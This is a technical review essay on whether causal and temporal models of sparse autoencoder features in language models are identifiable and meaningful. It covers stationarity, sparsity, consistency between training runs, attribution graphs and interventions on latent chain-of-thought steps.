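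*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly supports lagged modelling of relations across tokens. It fits weights that describe how a feature's past values contribute to its present direction, and most of these weights are positive across the lags. In the linear model's notation, they are the diagonal entries of B_τ, which Song and colleagues' examples leave out. Such persistence is a simpler explanation for some of the predictability of activations than influence between different features.

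*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) finds edges between features across both layers and tokens by changing features inside Pythia-70M. One edge runs from an early-layer feature for plural subject nouns, active on "dogs" in "the dogs that the woman sees", to a later-layer feature, active on the final token, that helps select a plural verb. Setting the first feature to its value for a singular noun strongly changed the distribution of the second, and the opposite change also had a large effect. Every earlier feature has some effect on every later one, so the method counts only sufficiently large effects as edges.

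## Whether activations meet the assumptions

The theorems apply to the relations found in Pythia only if Pythia's activations meet their assumptions. In the published version of their paper, Song and colleagues state that the structures recovered from real data "approximately satisfy" the assumed conditions. But these structures are the fitted matrices. Training pushes them towards sparsity and forces M̂ to be triangular, so they would appear to satisfy the conditions whatever the activations were like. The assumptions about the activations need separate evidence.

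| Assumption | Theorem | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | Linear | Good approximation, with likely exceptions |
| Linear relations | Linear | Little direct evidence |
| Statistics that do not change along the text | Linear and IDOL | Contradicted by measurements |
| Independent innovations | Linear and IDOL | Doubtful, no direct test |
| No more features than activation entries | Linear and IDOL | Violated in the main Pythia runs |
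| Smooth and positive density | IDOL | Violated if features are exactly zero |

### Linear mixing and linear relations

The linear model assumes that features combine linearly into activations and that the features depend linearly on one another. Either assumption can hold without the other.

SAEs provide evidence for linear mixing. Lubana and colleagues trained several kinds on a billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. The best was a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active features per token. It explained 72% to 79% of the variance, depending on the type of text, so a sparse sum of directions accounts for most of the variance. The rest could come from features the SAE missed or from structure that no such sum captures.

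Song and colleagues themselves cite a challenge to linear features, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, by Engels and colleagues (2024). Days of the week show what could go wrong, since they repeat in a cycle. Suppose a network places the seven days at equal distances around a circle:

x = cos θ · a_1 + sin θ · a_2

where θ is the angle of the day. The mixing is still linear, with two features, cos θ and sin θ. But the two are far from independent, because their squares always add up to 1. If all days are equally common, turning the circle by a seventh of a full turn also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the data cannot single out a_1 and a_2.

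One could instead use seven features, one per day, with only one active at a time. An SAE's penalty would favor this description, because it is 1 for every day, while the penalty for the two-feature description is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is at least 1 and usually more. But the seven directions all lie in one plane, so A no longer has the full column rank that the linear theorem requires. The two descriptions also give different graphs, since moving to the next day rotates the two features in the first but follows a ring of seven arrows in the second.

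Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations around some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for nearby points. A smooth change in the activation would then look like one feature switching off and another switching on.

The claim that features are linearly related is much stronger. For example, a feature for "appeals" might raise the feature for "affirmed" in a court opinion but not in a charity's appeal for money. The effect then depends on the product of the "appeals" feature and a feature for legal text, and a single coefficient can give only the average effect over the corpus. Adding a feature for "appeals in a legal text" would make the relation linear again. This works for any combination of features, but each combination needs another direction, so making the linear description more accurate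 makes the rank problem worse.

Song and colleagues defend linearity by arguing that many successful interpretability methods rely on linear approximations, that linear models are easier to understand, and that linear approximations capture much of the variance within particular contexts. Only the last argument is about accuracy, and it seems to support local linearity more than one set of coefficients for all texts. Nonlinear methods take more computation, which is a good reason to start with a linear model but doesn't make the model's assumptions more likely to be true.

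### Statistics that change along the text

The linear theorem uses one covariance matrix R(k) for each distance k between tokens. This makes sense only if the activations are stationary, so that tokens 50 and 51 are related in the same way as tokens 450 and 451.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether activations are stationary in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using text from the Pile. They compared the activations with an artificial series that had similar properties but was stationary by construction. The correlation between activations at tokens a given distance apart changed noticeably with position in the real data but hardly changed in the artificial series. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which activations at a given position vary between texts. It rose steadily along the text in both models but stayed nearly constant in the artificial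 series.

This does not by itself rule out fixed matrices B_τ. If a feature starts at zero and keeps 99% of its value from one token to the next, its variance reaches 63% of its final level after 50 tokens, 87% after 100 and 98% after 200. A fixed linear process can therefore produce changing statistics early in a text. But the intrinsic dimension was still rising after several hundred tokens, so this explanation would need features that persist even longer. Even then, the theorem's use of R(k) would not be valid while the process was still settling.

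Relations that actually change are a worse problem. Suppose a feature influences another with a coefficient of 0.8 in code and 0 in prose, and the corpus contains equal amounts of both. If the first feature has the same variance in both, a regression returns 0.4, which is wrong for every text. If its variance is nine times higher in code, the regression returns 0.72. With equal variances, the estimated innovation still contains the first feature's past value, multiplied by 0.4 in code and by −0.4 in prose. These errors cancel on average, so a test for correlation would not detect that the innovation depends on the past in every document.

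Changing averages can also create false edges. Suppose two features never influence each other or themselves. Each has an average of 1 in legal texts and 0 elsewhere, with independent noise of variance 1, and half the corpus is legal. Regressing each feature on the past values of both gives four coefficients of 1/6, which produce false lagged edges in both directions between the features. Each past value is evidence about whether the text is legal, so it helps predict the other feature.

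The model could avoid these false arrows by including a hidden feature for legal text. This feature would have to keep its value for a whole document, so its coefficient on its own past would have to be close to 1, near the limit the stability assumption allows.

### Independent innovations

Text seems unlikely to produce independent innovations with the same distribution at every token. When the tokenizer splits a word, the later pieces are usually easier to predict than the first word of a new sentence. Many features should therefore have large innovations at the same tokens and small ones at others. This may be one reason Song and colleagues found that the choice of tokenization critically affected identifiability in their evaluations.

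A shared change in size can bring back the rotation problem. Let the innovations at each token be

ε_1 = s · g_1

ε_2 = s · g_2

where g_1 and g_2 are independent standard Gaussians and s is small for predictable tokens and large for surprising ones. Each innovation has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it passes a test for non-Gaussianity. But rotating (g_1, g_2) does not change its distribution, so rotating (ε_1, ε_2) doesn't either. Heavy tails help only if the innovations are also independent, and here they are merely uncorrelated.

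Limiting the number of lags causes further dependence in the innovations. A name introduced in the first paragraph can directly affect activations hundreds of tokens later, and in a model with 20 lags that influence becomes part of the innovation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their form of temporal dependence may miss long-range relations.

The innovation term is called the "independence loss", but it measures only the average size of the innovations. One could test independence by computing the estimated innovations on new text and checking whether their absolute values are correlated across features or tokens. This would detect the shared changes in size and many of the changing relations.

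### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose a model with a weaker assumption. Their Temporal Feature Analysis, which the conference version calls a temporal SAE, divides each activation into a predictable part and a new part:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

The matrix D contains the feature directions. An attention layer computes the predictable features z_p,t as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. A standard SAE encoder then computes the new features z_n,t from what remains, x_t − D z_p,t. The sparsity penalty applies only to z_n,t, so the model assumes independence over time only for the new features.

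This resembles the linear temporal model, with z_p,t in place of the lagged sum and z_n,t in place of the innovation. But the attention weights change from token to token, so the model can use a name 300 tokens back in one sentence and the previous word in the next. The drawback is that it has no fixed matrix to interpret as a graph.

The attention layer uses the current activation x_t to decide how to weight earlier tokens, so the predictable part is not a forecast. The earlier finding that 500 preceding activations explain up to 80% of the variance has the same limitation, because that calculation fits the combination of preceding activations to the current one. Neither result measures how well past activations alone predict the current one, which is what matters for B_τ.

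The results on Gemma 2 2B give some idea of how much each part contributes. All rows except the last give the share of variance explained:

| Model or part | Simple stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Version with only a predictable part | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Predictable part of the full model | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
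| New part of the full model | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Predictable part's share of the norm | 76% | 81% | 74% |

The predictable part makes up about three quarters of the activation's length but explains little of its variance. One likely reason is that much of it is almost the same at every token, which adds length but not variance. Even the version with only a predictable part explains at most 40% of the variance, half of the 80% found earlier.

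In the first two rows, an SAE that treats tokens as independent and a model that relates them reconstruct the activations almost equally well, so reconstruction error can't show which assumption about time is correct. Better evidence would come from checking whether features behave sensibly over time. Lubana and colleagues report that their predictable features correctly parse garden-path sentences (which mislead the reader at first) and divide stories into events, and that existing SAEs did much worse on such tests.

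Another design favours features that persist across tokens. The simplest version would penalise changes:

‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖₁

For a feature with value 1 for 500 tokens, the penalty on changes is then 2, with 1 for switching on and 1 for switching off, while the usual penalty is 500. For a feature that is active for a single token, it is 2 instead of 1. The penalty on changes equals the innovation term of the linear model with M = 0 and B_1 fixed to the identity matrix, so it assumes that every feature persists and none influences another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* instead learns how strongly each feature persists.

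Favouring features that persist across tokens helps separate a document's topic from the details of a particular token, but it is less useful for separating two topics, because a blend of two features that change equally slowly changes just as slowly as either one.

### More features than dimensions

The linear theorem does not cover the main Pythia results, which use 3,072 features for 768 activation entries. With one lag, the covariance matrices R(0) and R(1) contain about 885,000 distinct entries, while B_1 alone has 9.4 million, so the missing information has to come from sparsity.

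Song and colleagues support their claim that sparse features keep the mapping invertible by citing work on overcomplete dictionaries, which are sets of directions with more members than the space has dimensions. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, explains the argument in more detail. The argument starts from the spark condition, which a dictionary A satisfies at level k if no two different feature vectors with at most k nonzero entries give the same activation.

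Three directions in a plane show why k matters:

a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1), a_3 = (1, 1)

If only one feature is active at a time, all activations lie on three lines, and the directions are visible in a plot. If two can be active at once, the activation (1, 1) could come from feature 3 alone or from features 1 and 2 together. In general, if up to k features can be active at once, the condition requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible if 2k exceeds the number of dimensions. With 25 active features in 768 dimensions, 2k is only 50, so there are easily enough dimensions to meet the condition.

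The condition guarantees unique feature values once the dictionary is known. Learning the dictionary also requires suitable data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer, which states that there is a set of

k · C(d, k)²

sparse feature vectors that determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns, provided every candidate dictionary satisfies the spark condition. Here d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 3,072 features with 25 active, this comes to about 10^125 examples, compared with 50 million tokens in the Pythia training data.

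That many examples are sufficient, but probably far more than necessary. In a simulation with 8 dimensions, 16 features and 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples. Song, Muhamed and colleagues used only 50,000, and the directions their TopK SAE learned had an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. A standard SAE scored 0.63, which is probably close to chance, since in 8 dimensions the best of 16 random directions has a cosine of almost 0.7 with a given direction.

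### Whether uniqueness covers dependent features

The uniqueness theorem allows dependent features, but it assumes that the data contain a sufficiently rich set of feature combinations, which dependent features may never produce. This problem did not arise in the simulation because the active features were chosen at random and given independent values.

Suppose a feature for full dates, z_2, is only ever active together with one for months, z_1. Then for any number c,

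z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 − c z_2) a_1 + z_2 (a_2 + c a_1)

The right side uses a different direction for dates and never has more active features than the left. When z_2 is zero, nothing changes, and when z_2 is nonzero, both features were already active. We therefore cannot use sparsity to determine whether a_2 or a_2 + c a_1 is the true direction. If the two features' values always have the same ratio when a date occurs, the right choice of c even makes the month feature zero on every date, leaving one fewer active feature. This is the absorption that SAEBench measures.

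Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs satisfy the spark condition because training encourages a round-trip property, meaning that decoding a sparse vector and encoding the result returns the same vector. If this holds for all k-sparse vectors, two different ones cannot decode to the same activation, since the encoder would have to return both. But perfect reconstruction ensures the property only for feature vectors that occur in the data. For example, if no text contains a date without a month, the property isn't guaranteed for a vector that represents one.

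A unique dictionary would let researchers treat the features as observed and estimate the relations among them in a second step, as described earlier for SAEs followed by regression, but it would not by itself extend the linear theorem.

### Features that are usually zero

IDOL assumes a positive density, which conflicts with the TopK filtering that Song and colleagues used. The filtering leaves at most 25 or 100 features active at each token, so the feature vectors lie on flat subspaces with at most 100 dimensions each. The density cannot be positive in the rest of the 3,072-dimensional space.

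Most features are rarely active. Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M, and almost 80% of those features were exactly zero on at least 99.88% of tokens.

If these zeros came from the SAE and the true features had small nonzero values instead, the density assumption would hold. But this would weaken the defence of the rank assumption for overcomplete dictionaries, because that defence relies on zeros to make the mapping invertible.

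The linear theorem needs no density assumption. It even allows innovations that are zero at most tokens, since such innovations are strongly non-Gaussian. But sparse innovations do not give sparse features. If

z_2 = 0.5 z_1 + ε_2

and z_1 is 2, then z_2 is zero only if ε_2 is exactly −1. If z_1 is 2.1, the innovation has to be exactly −1.05. An innovation that is independent of z_1 cannot keep matching it in this way when z_1 varies continuously, so feature 2 is almost always active when feature 1 is. Applied to text, every mention of a month would have to activate the feature for full dates. A feature that keeps 80% of its value from token to token would never quite return to zero either.

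TopK filtering sets many of these values to zero anyway. The estimated innovations must then cancel the predicted values, so the innovations depend on the other features, which violates the independence assumption.

Selecting for few active features, like penalising edges, favours the absorbed model. In the earlier example, an innovation in the month feature alone activates both original features at that token but only one absorbed feature.

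### Whether two training runs find the same features

If two SAEs trained on the same data with different random starting values find different features, the relations between those features mean little. Song, Muhamed and colleagues measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It pairs the feature directions of two runs one to one and averages the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

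PW-MCC = (1/d) Σ |cos(a_i, a′_i)|

where a′_i is the partner of a_i in the best matching. Unlike the ordinary MCC, PW-MCC does not require the true features.

Among several kinds of SAE trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with 500 million tokens, TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. For comparison, the best match for a given direction among 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The result is somewhat favourable because the training settings for each kind of SAE were chosen for the highest PW-MCC.

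Common features agreed much better than rare ones:

| Active tokens per million | Features | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–27,000 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 27,000–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Their simulations suggest a reason. When an SAE had far fewer features than the data, it learned a disproportionate number for common groups of features. The number it learned for a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group ten times as common received about 25 times as many. This left fewer for rare features, so a feature as specific as the one for people named Wynne is probably among the less reliable.

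Paired features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another step scored the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Twenty pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and twenty with a cosine below 0.11 averaged 1.71.

Earlier work found less agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues cite a finding that two standard SAEs shared as few as 30% of their features, from which some researchers concluded that SAE features are a useful decomposition but not a universal set. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of SAE, and an average cosine differs from a count of shared features. An average of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of the features match exactly and the rest are unrelated, or that every feature is 37 degrees away from its partner. The data lie between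 these extremes, with 83% of pairs having cosines above 0.58 and 8% below 0.34.

A relation between two features can recur across runs only if both features do. If 83% of features recur and edges connect features at random, about 69% of edges connect two recurring features. Even the relations between those features could differ between runs.

Two SAE runs can agree poorly even when a run has found all the true features, because each run uses its spare features differently. In one simulation, SAEs had 160 features for data with only 80 true ones. The learned directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Song's claim in *Understanding Language Models 2* may therefore be slightly too strong. It makes consistency a necessary condition for treating a feature as more than a convenient visualisation.

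High agreement between runs is not sufficient either. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, returns the same answer on every run and so has a PW-MCC of 1. But when two independent features have equal variance and unit-length directions 60 degrees apart, it returns the sum and the difference of those directions. The sum has a cosine of 0.87 with the true directions and the difference has a cosine of 0.5, for an average of 0.68. Both returned directions mix the two features equally.

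## What an edge between two features shows about the network

Even if the features and coefficients are correct, a lagged edge from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed" could mean that the first helps to predict the second, that the first influences the second in the process the linear model assumes, or that the network computes the second from the first. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

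### Prediction, influence and computation

Economists call the claim about prediction Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who proposed it in 1969. Feature j Granger-causes feature i if adding the past of j improves the best prediction of i from the past of every feature except j, including i. To test this, one fits a model that predicts i with and without the past of j and compares the errors.

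The earlier example of month names and full dates shows how Granger causality differs from influence. In that example, the month feature raises the date feature only within a token. If both innovations have variance 1, the best linear prediction of the date feature from its own past has an error variance of 1.31. Adding the month feature's past lowers this to 1.25. The month feature therefore Granger-causes the date feature, even though the lagged matrix has no edge between them.

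An entry of B_τ describes how feature i would change if something outside the process raised feature j and everything else that acts on feature i stayed the same. The identifiability theorems concern these influences, and they assume that the process generated the data. In a language model, the network computes the activations, and its computation need not resemble the assumed process.

Song and colleagues describe their results as "revealing information flow pathways during text generation". This is a claim about computation, so whether it is true depends on how the network passes information between tokens.

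### How a transformer passes information between tokens

Pythia and Gemma 2 are both transformers, like most current language models. In simplified form, a layer ℓ computes the activation at token t as

x_t^(ℓ) = x_t^(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

where the superscript gives the layer. Attention adds a weighted combination of information from the current and earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both ultimately depend on x_1^(ℓ−1), …, x_t^(ℓ−1), the activations one layer below. The previous token's activation at the same layer, x_(t−1)^(ℓ), is not among these inputs. Only higher layers use it.

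Suppose we run the network on a fixed text and change the "appeals" feature at layer 8 for one token. The layer-8 activations of all later tokens stay exactly the same, because information moves only upwards through the layers. The change therefore has no direct or indirect effect on the "affirmed" feature at layer 8 at any lag, however large the estimated coefficient.

When the network generates text, a change at layer 8 affects the layers above it, which may change the probabilities of the next token. If the network then samples a different token, that token becomes input and affects every layer. This is the only way a change at layer 8 can affect layer 8 or the layers below it at later tokens. The Pythia experiments used texts from the Pile, so each next token was already fixed and this route was absent. Therefore, none of the lagged edges found there can be an effect of one layer's features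 on the same layer's features at later tokens.

Instantaneous edges have a similar problem, because all features at one layer and token are readouts of a single vector, and the network does not compute one readout from another. If the estimated encoder inverts the mixing map exactly, adding the direction of feature 1 to the activation raises feature 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, whatever M contains.

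A lagged edge can still reflect a real computation. Each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, so a feature present at layer 7 is often still present at layer 8. Attention in layer 8 could use the layer-7 "appeals" feature to raise "affirmed" at a later token. Someone who analysed only layer 8 would then find an edge from "appeals" to "affirmed", even though attention used the layer-7 "appeals" feature and not its layer-8 copy. But the same edge can appear when the network passes no information between the tokens.

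### "Appeals", "affirmed" and regularities in text

Song and colleagues present the edge from "appeals" to "affirmed" as a case study. They read it as showing that the network reflects court procedure, since "affirmed" typically follows "appeals" when a higher court confirms a lower court's decision.

A network without attention would produce this edge too. Take Pythia's token embeddings, the vectors at the very bottom of the network, which depend only on the current token. Let feature 1 be 1 on "appeals" and 0 elsewhere, and let feature 2 do the same for "affirmed". Suppose that 50 tokens after "appeals", the probability of "affirmed" is 0.2, and that it is 0.001 otherwise. Regressing feature 2 on the value of feature 1 fifty tokens earlier then gives a coefficient of

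0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199

The coefficient describes legal writing, and the network has contributed nothing except a lookup table.

This suggests an easy control, which Song and colleagues do not report, of fitting the same model to the embeddings and comparing its edges with those from a deeper layer. If an edge is just as strong in the embeddings, computation in the network is not needed to explain it. An edge that appears only at the deeper layer would be more interesting, although it could still reflect a regularity among phrases instead of single tokens.

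Even in the text, "appeals" and "affirmed" appear together because both words belong to the genre of court opinions, not because one causes the other. The court's decision determines whether the opinion ends with "affirmed" or "reversed". Causal discovery on text has to deal with such hidden causes.

In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from tokens that have a temporal order and satisfy standard causal assumptions. The order settles the direction of the causal arrows, which conditional independences alone can leave open. Standard causal assumptions usually exclude hidden common causes, but a court's decision or a document's topic would be one.

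Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also tested whether transformers learn the statistical properties that causal discovery needs. They used synthetic sequences from mixtures of Markov chains, where each sequence comes from one of several chains and the next token depends only on the current one. The sequences AABA and ABAA start with the same token and contain the same transitions, so any such mixture gives them equal probability. The transformers learned this property, called Markov exchangeability, as well as conditional independences. They ranked probabilities correctly but did not match the exact values. These results concern relations between observed tokens, so they do not show whether an edge between hidden features is a step in the network's computation.

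A network can also represent a causal relation without having a matching edge between its features. For example, it could store the fact that rain causes wet streets without its rain feature ever raising its wet-street feature. Information about what causes what can be present in activations and affect a network's answers. In *Causal Discovery and Inference Through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte studied a network that answers counterfactual questions about causal models. They decoded a causal model from the network's activations, and editing that model changed the network's output in predictable ways.

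### Omitted features and the choice of layer

A date such as "On March 23" shows how a missing feature creates an edge. Suppose a feature for the start of a date raises a month feature one token later and a number feature two tokens later, each by one unit per unit of the start feature's value. The start feature has variance 1 and is independent across tokens, and the month and number features each also contain independent noise of variance 1. The month and number features do not influence each other.

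If the model omits the start feature, a regression finds a lagged edge of 0.5 from months to numbers, because the start of the date accounts for half the variance of the month feature and also determines part of the next number. More data would not remove this edge, but including the start feature would. Without that feature, the edge is correct as a statement about prediction, since Granger causality is always relative to the set of features considered.

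The choice of layer affects which features are missing. Suppose the start feature is present at layer 4, but later layers have overwritten it by layer 8. An analysis of layer 8 would find the false edge, even though an analysis of layer 4 could find the correct graph. If the overwritten feature were instead an intermediate step between two others, the layer-8 graph would show a direct edge where the network takes two steps.

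Lags can also change between layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) found that features for particular input tokens are common in early layers, and features that promote particular next tokens in late ones. An early feature for "affirmed" is active on the word itself, and a late feature that promotes the word is active one token earlier. The same regularity in the text could therefore appear with a lag of 50 at one layer and 49 at another.

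### Edges as summaries and hypotheses

Lagged edges can still be useful. An accurate set of lagged matrices would summarise how the features at one layer tend to follow one another across a whole corpus, which inspecting single features does not show. It could also help identify unusual texts, in which the expected features do not appear.

The edges can also suggest which relations to test inside the network. Song puts such tests last in *Understanding Language Models 2*: "stable variables first, identifiable structure second, interventions third". Starting from a short list of strong edges saves fewer experiments than the matrix's 9.4 million entries suggest, because editing a source feature once shows its effect on every possible target. A complete search over 3,072 features therefore needs 3,072 edits per text and token, which is feasible for a small model but much less so for a large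 one with millions of features.

Song's final step is to check whether the edges "survive manipulations of the model". An edge between two features in the same layer fails this test if taken literally, because changing one feature has no effect on the other when the text is fixed. Researchers first have to restate the edge as a claim about two different layers, or about text that the network generates.

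Behaviour can also be used earlier, to define the features themselves. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for directions in activations that must change to make a language model behave differently. They assume that, for each concept, there is a pair of behaviours such that changing this concept alone can sometimes turn one into the other, while changing any other single concept cannot. Under this assumption and a log-linear link between concepts and behaviour, they prove that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. In a simulation with two concepts and linear mixing, their method reached an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder.

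This approach starts with features that matter for behaviour, while the temporal model starts with features that reconstruct activations. However, the simulations have only two or three concepts, and the method does not estimate relations between them.

### Testing one edge by intervention

To test the edge from "appeals" to "affirmed" at layer 8, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose texts that the temporal model was not trained on and in which the "appeals" feature is active.
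2. Find the matching feature at a lower layer, change its value at one token, and let the network recompute all higher layers while the text stays fixed.
3. Measure the change in every layer-8 feature at that token, and the change in "affirmed" at layer 8 over the following tokens.
4. Compare the second measurement with what the temporal model predicts from the first.
5. Repeat this with edits of different sizes and signs, and with other source features for which the model predicts no effect.

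This tests whether attention carries information between the tokens. To test the route through generated text, one would edit layer 8 directly, sample many continuations with and without the edit, and compare the average values of "affirmed".

The prediction is not simply the coefficient of the edge, because an effect can also pass through other features and intermediate tokens. With one lag, if d is the change in the features at the edited token, the predicted change k tokens later is

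((I − M)⁻¹ B)^k d

In the month and date example, raising the month feature by 1 should raise the date feature by 0.25 at the next token and by 0.325 at the token after that, even though the lagged edge between them is zero. With several lags, predicting such effects requires the separate matrices B_τ instead of the aggregated matrix.

Such a test would not distinguish the original model from the absorbed model, in which a lagged edge replaces the instantaneous one. With the earlier mixing matrix, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), adding (1, 1) to the activation raises the month feature by 1 in the original model. In the absorbed model, it raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 0.5. Both models predict that the next activation changes by (0.75, 0.25). They agree for every edit because they imply the same regression of each activation on the previous one. The test could still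 show that both models are wrong about the network, if the measured response differs from their prediction.

Song and colleagues report no intervention on any of their edges. None of the later studies discussed above tests a lagged edge this way either, though other studies may have. Meherab and colleagues edited only their fitted model, and the study of grammatical number in Pythia-70M used its edits to find edges, so it had no separately estimated coefficients to check.

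### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to derive the edges from the network's weights. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic do this with attribution graphs, which describe how a network produces a particular next token for a single prompt.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces what the network's MLPs compute, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations. Each transcoder feature takes its input from the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer network on 50% of test prompts.

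For a given prompt, the researchers then add back the reconstruction errors as constants and hold the attention weights fixed, along with the factors that normalise activations. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the value of the source and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from s to t. Adding up all edges into t gives the target's value before its activation threshold. Every source is at an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier token, as the wiring requires, so two features at the same layer never have an edge between them.

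For the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the graph shows one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features that represent a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit the same. The researchers warn against reading much into the new last digit. It is what 9 + 9 would give, but suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

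They also tested influence between individual features in the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in the features downstream. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. This is good evidence, but the agreement partly follows from how the graph is built. With attention fixed, an edit changes directly connected features through the same linear weights that define the edge, so the test is almost certain to confirm direct edges. Effects over several steps are less certain, because the replacement model is less reliable there. One layer after an edit, its response resembled the original network's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

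For a court opinion, an attribution graph could show whether features at "appeals" contribute to a later feature that promotes "affirmed". A regularity in the text could not create such an edge by itself, since the edge needs a path through the network's weights. But the graph treats the attention weights as fixed, so it would not explain why attention connected these two tokens. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It misses the main step, in which attention selects "Sally" because the word before it matches the current "Aunt". The graphs also contain error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, which make some of the omitted causes visible but do not explain them.

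An attribution graph applies to a single prompt, whereas a lagged matrix summarises a corpus. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for weights that hold across prompts. They computed a virtual weight V_(s→t) between each pair of features from the overlap between the source's output directions and the target's input direction. Many of the largest virtual weights connected features that are never active together and so probably have no effect in practice. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by how strongly the two features occur together:

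V_(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

More of the strongest connections then made sense, but some pairs with tiny virtual weights scored highly just because they often occur together. So this summary also depends partly on regularities in the data. It covers only paths within a token and leaves out attention, so it cannot replace the lagged matrices.

### Editing steps of a latent chain of thought

Some models pass top-layer activations directly to the next step. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In a latent chain of thought, these steps are hidden vectors instead of text. The Coconut method, for example, uses the final hidden state of one step as the input to the next, whereas an ordinary model would sample a token and use that. An edge from one step's state to the next can therefore represent a real computational step.

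Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied Coconut and CODI, which trains a model to match some of the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. They used GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as base models, with six latent steps each. In their main experiment, they set the hidden state of one step to zero, let the model recompute the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed.

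On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, removing a step by setting its state to zero changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers from several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the share was mostly below 10%. The effect depended on which step was removed and was often largest in the middle. A state of all zeros may be unlike anything the model normally encounters, but replacing the state with an average or adding noise gave similar patterns across steps in the model where these edits were compared.

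To measure influence between steps, Li and colleagues edited step t and read out the model's answer at a later step s. The strength of the edge is

W_(t,s) = average KL( p_s before the edit ‖ p_s after the edit )

where p_s is the probability distribution over the tokens of the correct answer at step s. For comparison, they divided written chains of thought into up to six steps and measured influence in the same way. On GSM8K, at least 60% of the influence in written reasoning was between neighbouring steps, compared with the third one would expect if all pairs had equal influence. Latent reasoning had much more influence that skipped steps, and in Coconut it often ran from an early step directly to the last one.

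How each step feeds into later ones may explain part of this contrast. For written reasoning, a step's state is the last-layer activation at its final token. In an ordinary transformer, no later token takes that activation as input, so editing it alone could affect later steps only through the next sampled token. In Coconut, the edited vector itself is fed into the next step, and attention can make information from it available to all later steps.

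The edges also depend on what one measures. On yes-or-no questions, the usual readout strongly favoured one answer from early on, but a separate probe of the same hidden states showed considerable support for both answers until the last step. An edit could therefore change what a state contains but have little effect on the answer distribution, which would make W small.

These edges connect whole hidden states, not individual features, and nobody estimated them from unedited activations first. But Coconut would be a good test of the linear temporal model. One could record the hidden states for many problems, fit the lagged matrices, and use them to predict how each edit changes the features at later steps. Each problem has only six steps, but the GSM8K training set has about 386,000 problems, which would give more than two million states.
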